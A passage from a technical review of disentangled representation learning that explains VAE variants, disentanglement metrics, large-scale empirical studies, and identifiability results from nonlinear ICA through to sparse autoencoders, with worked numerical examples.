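| Two units, independent factors | 4.61 | 0 | 18.4 | 4.6 |

The β-VAE penalty is the same whether two units encode the same factor or two different ones. Training still discourages duplication because the second copy adds only 0.35 nats of information and so does little to improve the reconstruction. If β multiplies only the total correlation, raising it penalizes duplicated factors but not separate ones.

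Chen and colleagues call their version of this the β-TCVAE. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference in their tests, which supports adjusting only the total correlation. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE objective. This is the same objective as the β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ, but the two methods estimate the total correlation differently.

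An estimate is necessary because q(z) is an average over all N training images, and computing it exactly would take a pass through the data at every step. For a batch of M images, with z(nᵢ) drawn from the encoder's distribution for image nᵢ, Chen and colleagues use

E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log[(1/NM) Σⱼ q(z(nᵢ)|nⱼ)]

A sampled value is usually far more probable under its own image's distribution than under any other image's. The batch therefore has to include that image, and the weights have to account for its presence. The method needs no additional network, but it underestimates E[log q(z)] on average.

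Kim and Mnih train a second network, called a discriminator. They shuffle each unit's values separately among the images in a batch, which preserves each unit's distribution but destroys any dependence between units. The discriminator learns to output the probability D that a set of values is unshuffled, and the average of log[D/(1 − D)] over the unshuffled sets estimates the total correlation. If the discriminator can't distinguish shuffled from unshuffled sets, D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. If D is 0.88 for every unshuffled set, the estimate is about 2 nats, roughly the value for the two copies in the table. Training was stable with batches of 64 for ten units, although *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* warns that a discriminator may overfit.

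Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, set out to bring q(z) closer to the prior, which means reducing the total correlation and the per-unit terms together. They leave the weight on mutual information at 1. Since this distance has no simple formula either, their DIP-VAE matches only the covariances, which the program can compute directly from a batch:

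λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

In DIP-VAE-I, C is the covariance matrix of the means μ, so every unit's mean has to vary across images. If there are more units than factors, several units may share one factor. In DIP-VAE-II, C also includes the noise. An unused unit already has variance 1 from its noise alone, so this version is more suitable when there are few factors. Both versions can miss dependence that covariance doesn't measure. For example, if one unit carries the direction of a head, z, and another carries (z² − 1)/√2, their covariance is zero for normally distributed z, even though the first unit determines the second.

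Kim and Mnih note that a low total correlation isn't enough for disentangling, since units that are all pure noise have a total correlation of zero. They also concede that their definition of disentangling doesn't allow for correlations among the factors. In photographs where only men have beards, a penalty on total correlation would discourage a model from having accurate separate units for beards and gender.

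Even when the factors are independent and the units are informative, one can mix the units and undo the mixing in the decoder, as in a linear autoencoder. For example, one unit might carry lighting and another pose, with values that are independent and standard normal. Dividing their sum and their difference by √2 gives two new units that are also independent and standard normal, so the total correlation is still zero, but each new unit depends equally on lighting and pose.

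### Why the units line up with factors at all

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that rotating the units like this leaves the VAE objective unchanged, provided the encoder can rotate its noise as well. The usual encoder can't, because its covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that for a given image each unit has its own noise level and is uncorrelated with the others. They assume that designers chose a diagonal matrix mainly for convenience, which is why the title says "by accident".

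An image and a decoder together imply a distribution over the values that the hidden units could have had, called the true posterior. For the two earlier factors, with V = 100 and V = 4, the true posterior at β = 1 has precisions of 100 and 4 (precision is 1 divided by variance), so it is shaped like an ellipse five times as long in the weak direction as in the strong one. If each factor has its own unit, the ellipse lines up with the axes and the encoder can match it exactly.

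Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the ellipse lying diagonally, and the encoder can't express the correlation it would need. The VAE objective then falls short of the true log-probability of the image by the size of the mismatch. For the best distribution available to the encoder, this is

½ log(Λ₁₁Λ₂₂ / det Λ)

where Λ is the precision matrix of the true posterior. The turn makes both diagonal entries equal to (100 + 4)/2 = 52, while the determinant stays at 400. The cost is ½ log(52²/400), or about 0.96 nats per example. If the two precisions are equal, the ellipse is a circle and turning the axes costs nothing.

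Rolínek and colleagues get a similar result by analysing the decoder. They fix the units' total precision and ask how to distribute it so that noise in the units disturbs the reconstruction least. In an example with two units and three outputs, rotating the units by 45 degrees more than doubles the smallest achievable error. In general, the best arrangement makes the units' effects on the pixels perpendicular to each other, as in principal component analysis. For nonlinear decoders, this holds only locally, around each image. The proof also covers only one part of the loss and assumes that every unit either has little noise or goes unused. That assumption fitted their experiments for over 90% of the training time.

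They tested the explanation by letting the encoder of a β-VAE produce correlated noise. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism, because they changed little else. But a score of 0.33 suggests that the mechanism still leaves a lot of mixing.

The axes a model learns thus depend on how much each factor affects the reconstruction, and they needn't match the concepts people use. Moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up or down, so the linear analysis gives no reason to expect one unit for horizontal position and another for vertical position rather than two units for diagonal directions. Kim and Mnih's β-VAE did separate horizontal from vertical position, so something outside this analysis must have caused the separation,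 possibly the square frame of the images.

Training can even lead units to represent mixtures of factors instead of individual factors. Suppose that hair length and face width vary independently but affect many of the same pixels, and that the true posterior's precision matrix over these two factors has diagonal entries of 10 and off-diagonal entries of 5.4. Giving each factor its own unit then adds a penalty of ½ log(100/70.8), or 0.17 nats per image, while using units for their sum and difference adds none. The objective would therefore favour one unit for "longer hair and a wider face" and another for "longer hair and a narrower face".

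### Choosing the axes on purpose

Some newer objectives refine the independence penalty without affecting this choice. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) repeatedly splits the total correlation further. With four units, for instance, the split can separate the dependence within each of two pairs from the dependence between the pairs. This gives finer control over which units may depend on each other, but if the units are independent and normal, all these parts are zero at every angle.

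A different prior changes the mechanism. Rolínek and colleagues mention the ISA-VAE, whose prior is not the same in all directions. A sparse prior is another example. If its log-probability falls with Σ|zⱼ|, it favours activity concentrated in a few units, as Olshausen and Field's penalty did. The objective then depends on the choice of axes even when the factors affect the pixels equally.

A sparse prior suits factors that are usually near zero, but horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are spread evenly. If two units each carry one position, scaled to variance 1, the average of |z₁| + |z₂| is 1.73. If they carry the two diagonal directions, it is 1.63. A sparse prior favours the smaller sum, so it would favour units that mix the two positions, and sparsity would work against disentangling.

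Quantised units rule out rotation more directly. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), each unit takes one value from a list of K learned values, and a discriminator estimates the total correlation, as in FactorVAE. If two units have ten possible values each, their sum can take 19 values, so a unit with ten values can't represent it.

But other mixtures remain possible. If a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, then the last digit of a + b is independent of b and also equally likely to be any digit. A layer with one unit for that last digit and one for b has no total correlation and loses no information, although the first unit mixes both factors. Such a code might be harder for a decoder to learn, since a small change in a can make the digit jump from 9 to 0, but the independence penalty does not prevent it.

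## How well do these objectives separate the factors when measured?

Independent units can still mix lighting with pose, so to find out what a layer has learned one has to compare its units with the factors themselves. For that, someone has to know the factors. Most studies therefore use images that a program or a controlled photo session produced from a list of factors:

| Data set | Images | Known factors |
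|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on black | Shape, size, orientation, horizontal and vertical position |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Car model, height and direction of view |
| SmallNORB | Grey photographs of toys | Kind of toy, height and direction of view, lighting |
| Shapes3D | An object in a coloured room | Colours of floor, wall and object, shape, size, direction of view |

Ordinary photographs make poor test data because nobody has a complete list of what varies in them. A unit that follows the direction of the light would look meaningless to a researcher whose labels cover only age and smiles. In a generated collection, the factors are known, and a researcher can hold the size of a shape fixed while everything else varies. But the factors in these collections are independent by design. The objectives assume this independence, so good results here may not carry over to other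 data.

### What the scores count

Higgins and colleagues introduced a score together with the β-VAE. They pick a factor, such as object size, and draw pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. For each unit, they average the absolute difference between its two activations over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. If one unit encodes only size, its average difference is near zero whenever size is the shared factor, which makes that factor easy to identify.

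Kim and Mnih noticed that the classifier can succeed without a unit for every factor. If four of five factors have clean units and none of those units shows a small difference, the shared factor must be the fifth. Their FactorVAE score uses a simpler rule. It holds one factor fixed across a batch, divides each unit's variance over the batch by its usual variance, and picks the unit with the smallest ratio. Each unit is then matched to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit was picked. This rule tolerates some mixing. A unit whose variance is 90% position and 10% size still has the smallest ratio when position is fixed. When size is fixed, a cleaner size unit has a smaller ratio, so both factors count as found.

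The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues needs no fixed factors, only labels. For each factor, one measures how many bits of information each unit carries about it and takes the gap between the best unit and the runner-up:

MIG = average over factors of (I_best − I_second) / H

where H is the factor's entropy. A factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best unit holds 1.5 bits about it and the next holds 0.5, the factor scores (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If two units hold equal amounts, it scores 0, even if each of them carries all 2 bits and nothing else.

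Eastwood and Williams proposed three measures instead of one: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train a predictor for each factor on all the units and record how much it relies on each unit. Disentanglement is high when each unit matters for only one factor, and completeness is high when each factor depends on only one unit. Informativeness is how accurately the units predict the factors. A unit's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the factors, with the entropy scaled to equal 1 when the importance is spread evenly. With five factors, a unit whose importance is 90% for position and 10% for size scores about 0.80.

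These scores can disagree completely. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, each take the values 0 to 3. The table compares a layer with one unit for each factor, a layer with two copies of each of those units, and a layer whose only active unit has the value 4a + b.

| Score | One unit per factor | Two copies of each | One unit for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE classifier | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
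| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (chance) |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 0.5 for completeness assumes that the predictor relies equally on both copies. The β-VAE classifier does well on the mixed unit because images that share a differ by 1.25 on average in this unit, while images that share b differ by 5, so a threshold between these values is enough to tell which factor they share. The mixed unit gets the maximum MIG score because no other unit carries information about either factor. DCI disentanglement is therefore a better first check than MIG for whether each unit represents a single factor.

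Trained models show milder versions of the same problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compare a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one varies their units. The FactorVAE has the higher MIG, 0.66 to 0.33, but the lower DCI disentanglement, 0.77 to 0.94. Across many models, most scores agreed strongly on dSprites and more weakly on other data. Results also depend on how one measures the relation between units and factors. For one model, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled pair when measured with boosted trees (predictors built from many small decision trees), but viewing direction and wall colour did when measured with mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both measures.

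### What thousands of models showed

A high score for a new objective may come from the objective itself, careful tuning or luck. To separate these causes, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They used six methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which gradually lets more information through the hidden layer. The seven data sets were the four above and three variants of dSprites, with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds or pieces of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength to vary the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. All the models had ten hidden units and the same network architecture.

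The penalties mostly did what their designers intended. As they got stronger, the total correlation of the sampled activations generally fell. But people who use a VAE's hidden units nearly always take the means μ and leave out the noise, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. (DIP-VAE-I, which works on the means directly, was the exception.)

Noise can hide dependence in this way. Suppose the means of two nearly unused units each have a variance of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.99, and sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each unit. The sampled values then have a correlation of about 0.01 and a total correlation of practically zero, while the total correlation of the means is 1.96 nats, as high as for the duplicate units in the previous section.

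The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, averaged over scores and data sets. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed, and no method was consistently best. The exact shares depend on which penalty strengths the researchers tried, and a narrower range would have reduced the share explained by strength. Still, the large effect of the seed means that training the same network on the same data with the same objective can produce quite different units.

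Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to recognise good runs without labels, but reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one labelled data set and transferring them to another. With the same score on both data sets, the transferred settings did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guesswork. When the score also changed, the figure was 54.9%. Even with labels for the target data set and the same score, it was only 80.7%, because the new run had a new seed.

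They also tested whether disentangling helps with prediction. For each model, they trained predictors to recover the true factors from the hidden units, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to allow more accurate predictions on the versions of dSprites and somewhat on Shapes3D, but much less on Cars3D. To see whether disentangled units need fewer examples, they divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a model that reaches 60% and then 90% gets 0.67. Higher disentanglement didn't reliably raise this ratio.

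The ratio is a weak test because a useless layer that allows 20% accuracy with any number of examples gets a perfect score of 1. Locatello and colleagues also tested only one kind of task, recovering the factors. In their 2020 version, they cite other work in which disentangling did help, with abstract visual puzzles and with fairness. They did not test in either version whether people find the higher-scoring units easier to interpret.

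### In defence of inductive biases

The same researchers prove that no method can find the right units from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model and the data. They add that the task may still be possible in practice. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit equally well, and a suitable bias could favour the right units.

Rolínek and colleagues showed that VAEs do have such a bias, because the usual restriction on the encoder's noise favours some axes over others. Locatello and colleagues found partial support for this account in their own models, which seldom used several units to encode one factor and nothing else.

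Another reply is to select runs by how well they agree. The Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) of Duan and colleagues compares models trained with different seeds and ranks a model higher when its units match those of the others, ignoring order and sign. Factors can be mixed in many more ways than they can be separated, so agreement between runs suggests separation. But it doesn't prove separation, because if the objective favours one unit for "longer hair and a wider face", every run may learn that unit, and the runs will agree on a mixture.

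### When the factors are correlated

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the factors are correlated and the prior makes the units independent, a model that fits the data perfectly has to be entangled. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. A model with separate, independent units for height and foot length would also generate tall people with tiny feet, which the training data hardly contain, so it can't match the data perfectly.

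To measure the effect, they trained 2,880 models with the same six methods, mostly on data in which they had correlated one pair of factors. A further 1,380 models used paired examples. In Shapes3D, for instance, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. σ is the typical departure from this rule, where each factor runs from 0 to 1. The table gives their entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate.

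| Correlation in Shapes3D | Size and viewing angle | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When the correlation was strong, one unit typically followed the shared trend, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large angles, and another followed departures from it. The effect was much smaller in dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and in images of a robot arm (0.20 against 0.16). Scores averaged over all factors can hide the problem because the other pairs of factors remain well separated.

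Labels alone don't remove the conflict. Suppose two factors each have two equally common values and agree in 90% of images. The factors then share 0.53 bits of information, and so do any two units that encode them exactly. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) concludes that independence is the wrong goal for such data, even with full supervision, and proposes conditional independence instead. For example, among people of the same height, the height unit should give no information about the foot-length unit.

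### Handling new combinations

If a layer has one unit for shape and one for position, it should easily handle a new combination of the two, because each value is familiar on its own. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) presented this as a benefit of disentangling. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested it in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* by leaving images out of the training set and having models reconstruct them.

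The easiest test on dSprites divided each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and left one out of the training data: small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, about a sixth of all combinations, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test left out everything on the right. The models were a VAE, two β-VAEs and three FactorVAEs.

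All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled they were. When the target was a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training. The researchers then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled by definition, but it still failed to draw the missing squares. So the problem isn't only in the units. The decoder also has to learn that any shape can appear in any position, and the training didn't require it to.

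This is relevant to the claim that changing a unit changes only its factor. Even if a shape unit is perfectly readable, setting it to "square" on the right-hand side would produce something other than a square.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that encoders, too, were typically unreliable on images outside the training distribution, whatever their degree of disentanglement. More encouragingly, one of Träuble and colleagues' models reconstructed combinations of size and viewing angle that had zero probability in training, although its units mixed the two. They examined this model mainly by looking at its reconstructions and hidden activations, so the result is weaker evidence than Montero's comparison. In both studies, though, handling new combinations didn't depend on having separate units.

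Some researchers suspect that a single number is too limited to represent a factor. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that the studies that found no benefit from disentanglement, or even a negative relation, had used VAEs with one number per factor, and it explores vectors instead. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relation between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations of factors unclear, and focuses on factors that interact, where existing methods are known to struggle.

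### Units that match neurons

The best evidence that a β-VAE's axes are more than an accident of training comes from a comparison with neurons in macaques. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on the same photographs, without labels, and tested whether single units matched single neurons.

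For each neuron, they predicted its firing rate from all of a model's units and checked whether the prediction relied on one unit or many. This is DCI completeness with neurons in place of factors. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they tried, including an ordinary VAE, principal component analysis, a network trained to recognise faces and a largely handcrafted face model. Its score fell sharply when they replaced the neurons' responses with linear mixtures of those responses. One would expect the match to hold for single neurons but not for their mixtures if the model and the brain used similar axes.

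The study also supports choosing models by agreement between seeds. Across 400 β-VAEs, the UDR score correlated at 0.96 with how well the models matched neurons, and the relation also held among models with the same β. In a preprint of the study, *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020) report using the activity of twelve neurons to reconstruct faces that were not in the model's training data. The closest competing models needed twice as many neurons.

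The β-VAE scored as well as equally small subsets of the neurons themselves, but even those subsets fell short of the maximum score because many neurons respond alike. The score doesn't account for whether one unit predicts many neurons. It measures how concentrated the prediction is, not how much of the firing it explains.

A unit that matches neurons isn't necessarily readable to people, either. The researchers asked 300 people to label the 11 units of one model from a list of 17 options. On average, 32.1% chose a unit's most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest unit to 10.9% for the least clear, which had no obvious name.

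In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) report that raters could interpret most units in a similar model and that the units predicted human brain scans well. Each point in such a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so the scans can't confirm that the units match single neurons.

### Natural images in 2025 and 2026

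Researchers still test new methods mostly on generated images. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports FactorVAE and DCI scores on Cars3D, Shapes3D and a rendered version of the robot-arm images. It also swaps single factors between two images, such as the wall colour of a room, and shows that the other properties stay the same. This directly tests what the units control, but only on images with a handful of independent factors.

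Researchers often can't compute these scores on real images and have to measure something else. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) starts from a model trained with some supervision on a textured version of dSprites and adapts it to microscope images. Those images lack the necessary labels, so the study computes the scores on the textured sprites again. The learned units have a MIG of 40% on the sprites, compared with 3% for the features of DINO, a large pretrained vision network. This shows that the units still separate the sprites' factors after adaptation, but not whether they separate the factors of the cells.

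The celebrity photographs in the CelebA collection are labeled for attributes such as smiling. On these photographs, *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) estimates the mutual information between two groups of hidden units, one for what changes with a chosen condition and one for what doesn't. A low value means the groups share little information, but each unit within a group could still mix several factors.

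A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, might supply missing labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) tried this on sequences of images and found that the resulting scores differed from those based on true labels but ranked the methods in almost the same order. If that also holds for photographs, researchers could at least compare methods on them. But a ranking doesn't show how well even the best method separates the factors, and the vision-language model can only judge factors it can recognise.

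## Why can the data alone not settle which units are learned?

All these scores need labels or a stand-in for them, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out good runs without labels. Part of the reason is that models with very different hidden units can give every data set exactly the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

### Turning two Gaussian units

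Take again a model with two independent standard normal units, z₁ for lighting and z₂ for pose. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Squaring and adding gives u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and rotation doesn't change areas. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂, which means they are also independent and standard normal.

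Let g be the decoder that produces an image from z₁ and z₂. A second decoder can take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back by 45 degrees and then apply g. If lighting and pose both have the value 1, the units are (1, 1) in the first model and (1.41, 0) in the second, but both decoders produce the same image. Both models sample their units from the same distribution, so they generate every image with the same probability. Someone with infinitely many images couldn't tell which model had produced them, although each unit of the second model mixes lighting with pose. The argument works for any other angle.

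*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that the VAE is not identifiable, and extends it to any prior that is the same for all inputs. The argument applies to the probability of the data, but Rolínek and colleagues showed that the VAE's training objective can depend on the angle.

### The same freedom in an RBM

An RBM has this freedom if its hidden units take real values and each adds ½γh² to the energy. Let Iⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ be the total input to hidden unit j. Integrating over all hidden values gives

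log P(v) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + (1/2γ) Σⱼ Iⱼ² + constant

With two hidden units, the second sum is I₁² + I₂², the squared length of the vector (I₁, I₂). Rotating the weights between the two units turns this vector without changing its length, so the probability of every v stays the same.

Tubiana and colleagues write the result as a set of interactions between visible units. The interaction between units i and j is the product of their weights, summed over the hidden units and divided by γ. If pixel i has weights of 3 and 1 to the two hidden units, and pixel j has weights of 1 and 2, the sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating both pairs of weights by 45 degrees changes them to 2.83 and −1.41 for pixel i and 2.12 and 0.71 for pixel j, and the sum is again 6 − 1 = 5. If the hidden units have a bias term θh, the rotation also shifts the pixels' effective biases, but adjusting aᵢ can compensate for this.

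Binary hidden units don't have this freedom. Each contributes log(1 + e^(bⱼ + Iⱼ)) to log P(v). With zero biases, two units with inputs (2, 0) contribute 2.82 in total. Rotating the inputs by 45° to (1.41, 1.41) raises the total to 3.26, so the original and rotated weights describe different distributions.

### The general theorem

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the task of recovering independent sources from observed mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the function that mixes the sources is unrestricted. The roundness of the normal distribution is therefore not the only cause of the problem.

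*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction that turns any two variables into two independent ones. For two neighbouring pixels, for example, the construction keeps the first pixel's brightness and replaces the second's with its rank among all images in which the first pixel is equally bright. The ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the first pixel's brightness, so the rank is independent of it. The first pixel's brightness and the rank together still determine the second pixel's brightness. If independence were the only criterion, a single pixel would therefore be a good hidden unit, which is absurd.

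Locatello and colleagues proved a theorem that applies this to disentangling. Let z be two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

Suppose the horizontal and vertical positions of a shape are independent and spread evenly, as in dSprites. Such a function can convert each position to the standard normal value with the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. A shape at the 84th percentile in both directions has normal values of about (1, 1), which rotate to (1.41, 0), or the 92nd and 50th percentiles. The new units are independent and evenly spread, like the old ones, but each depends on both positions. This mixing therefore does not require normally distributed units, because a nonlinear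 decoder can convert other continuous distributions into normal ones and back.

The theorem shows that no method can recover the true factors for every possible source of data without further assumptions. If a method recovers z perfectly from one source, there is another source that produces the same images from f(z). Given the same images, the method returns the same units, which completely mix the second source's factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises that even infinitely many images don't help.

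The theorem does not rule out learning the true factors with a suitable inductive bias. The decoder for f(z) has to undo the conversions and the turn before producing an output, so it may well be more complicated than the decoder for z. A network biased towards simple decoders could then learn z, provided that the simpler decoder is also the true one. The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

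### Linear mixtures and sparse activity

If the decoder must be linear, it can't convert one distribution into another, so the shape of the distributions matters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the classical result: with Gaussian sources, any rotation fits equally well, but linear ICA recovers independent sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian and the mixing is invertible.

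If two independent sources are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, rotating them by 45 degrees changes the four possible pairs to (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0). The rotated values are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one is zero the other isn't, so a search for independent units would reject them. The assumption of linear mixing is reasonable for some recordings, such as those from several microphones that pick up the same speakers in a room with little echo. It is poor for photographs, because turning a head moves edges and hides surfaces instead of adding a fixed pattern.

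Sparsity is one way of being non-Gaussian. Rotating the activity (1, 0) by 45 degrees spreads it over both units and raises its L1 length (the sum of absolute values) from 1 to 1.41. Olshausen and Field's penalty also rises under this rotation. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly contrasts principal component analysis, where rotation leaves the loss unchanged, with sparse dictionary learning, where rotation generally destroys the sparsity.

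When both units are active, however, the turned units have the smaller L1 length, because (1, 1), with length 2, becomes (1.41, 0), with length 1.41. The penalty therefore depends on the average over the data. Suppose each unit independently has the value 1 on a share p of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The average L1 length is 2p for the original units and √2(2p − p²) for the turned units. If p = 0.1, these are 0.20 and 0.27, so an L1 penalty favours the original units. If p = 0.8, they are 1.60 and 1.36, so it favours the turned units. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59. Sparsity can therefore single out units for features that most inputs lack, such as particular edges or pen strokes, but not units for properties that nearly every input has, such as lighting or position.

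Sparse weights can single out axes in the same way. If one RBM unit connects only to pixel 1 and another only to pixel 2, a turn connects both units to both pixels and doubles the weight penalty of Tubiana and colleagues.

### A further observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues allow the decoder to be nonlinear but require another observed variable for each input, such as a class label or the time of a measurement. The units must be independent of one another for each value of this variable.

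Suppose the extra variable is the segment of a long recording, and the two units have variances of 4 and 1 in one segment. Rotating them by 45 degrees would give both a variance of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6, which violates the requirement that they be independent within a segment. One segment isn't enough to rule out every rotation, because a decoder could rescale the units until their joint distribution is round and then rotate them freely. If the variances are 1 and 4 in another segment, no single rescaling makes the distribution round in both segments.

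The theorem for nonlinear decoders has several conditions:

- Different settings of the units must produce different noise-free data.
- The extra variable must change the distribution of each unit, and these changes must not be tied together. If it changes one property of each of n units, such as the variance, it needs at least n + 1 values, and if it changes both mean and variance, it needs 2n + 1.
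- Changing only the means of Gaussian units is not enough, because the same rotation could then apply to every segment.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, the data determine the units except for their order and a separate transformation of each unit. The guarantee for a VAE also requires infinite data, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that finds the best solution.

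In simulations with five sources and 40 segments, the learned units had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. The simulated data met the theorem's conditions by design, but real data often won't. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so different orientations can produce identical images. A label with two values, such as "cat" and "dog", can't determine ten units, because that takes at least 11 values. Recordings divided into many segments are more promising, provided each source varies in its own way. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof.

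### Sparse decoders

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) presents a sparse VAE that needs no extra variable and allows the factors to be correlated. Each observed variable depends on only a few hidden units. The key assumption is that every factor has at least two anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on that factor alone and in the same way as each other. In a collection of articles, for example, two words might appear only in connection with sport.

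Rotating the units would make each anchor depend on two of them. The researchers prove that the covariances of the data reveal which variables are anchors, so nobody has to specify them beforehand. The proof assumes that each factor varies more than it covaries with any other factor. If every article about sport also discussed politics, the words would give no way to separate the two topics. The proof also assumes that two anchors of one factor covary more strongly with each other than with non-anchor variables. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) strengthens the result by proving, under somewhat different assumptions, that the correlations of the data also determine the number of factors.

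Moran and colleagues tested the method on seven variables generated from two factors. Their model started with five units and correctly disconnected three, even though the factors had a correlation of 0.6. In further tests, the model always separated the factors better than an ordinary VAE, but its scores fell once the correlation exceeded 0.4. On film ratings, one unit grouped *Alien* and *Gattaca* with other science fiction, and another grouped animated children's films.

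Anchors are plausible for words, genes and ratings, where each variable means the same thing in every example. Moran and colleagues say that the model is not reasonable for photographs, because a given pixel may show a nose in one image and sky in the next. They also do not guarantee that their training algorithm finds the solution the theorem identifies.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of other models usually have many more hidden units than input dimensions. The decoder reconstructs each input as x = Dz, where each column of D is one hidden unit's direction and at most k entries of z are nonzero. Because D has more columns than x has dimensions, several values of z may give the same x even if D is fixed.

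*Position* (2025), by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, explains the classical condition for uniqueness. The spark of the dictionary D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no input has two descriptions with k or fewer active units. If two different descriptions z and z′ of this kind gave Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption. To determine D itself, the activations must also vary enough to cover the possible combinations of active units. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard.

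Other results from 2025 and 2026 replace this condition or add to it:

- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when the number of features is unknown and larger than the number of dimensions. Among other conditions, it limits how many features one input can contain and requires at least as many inputs as features.
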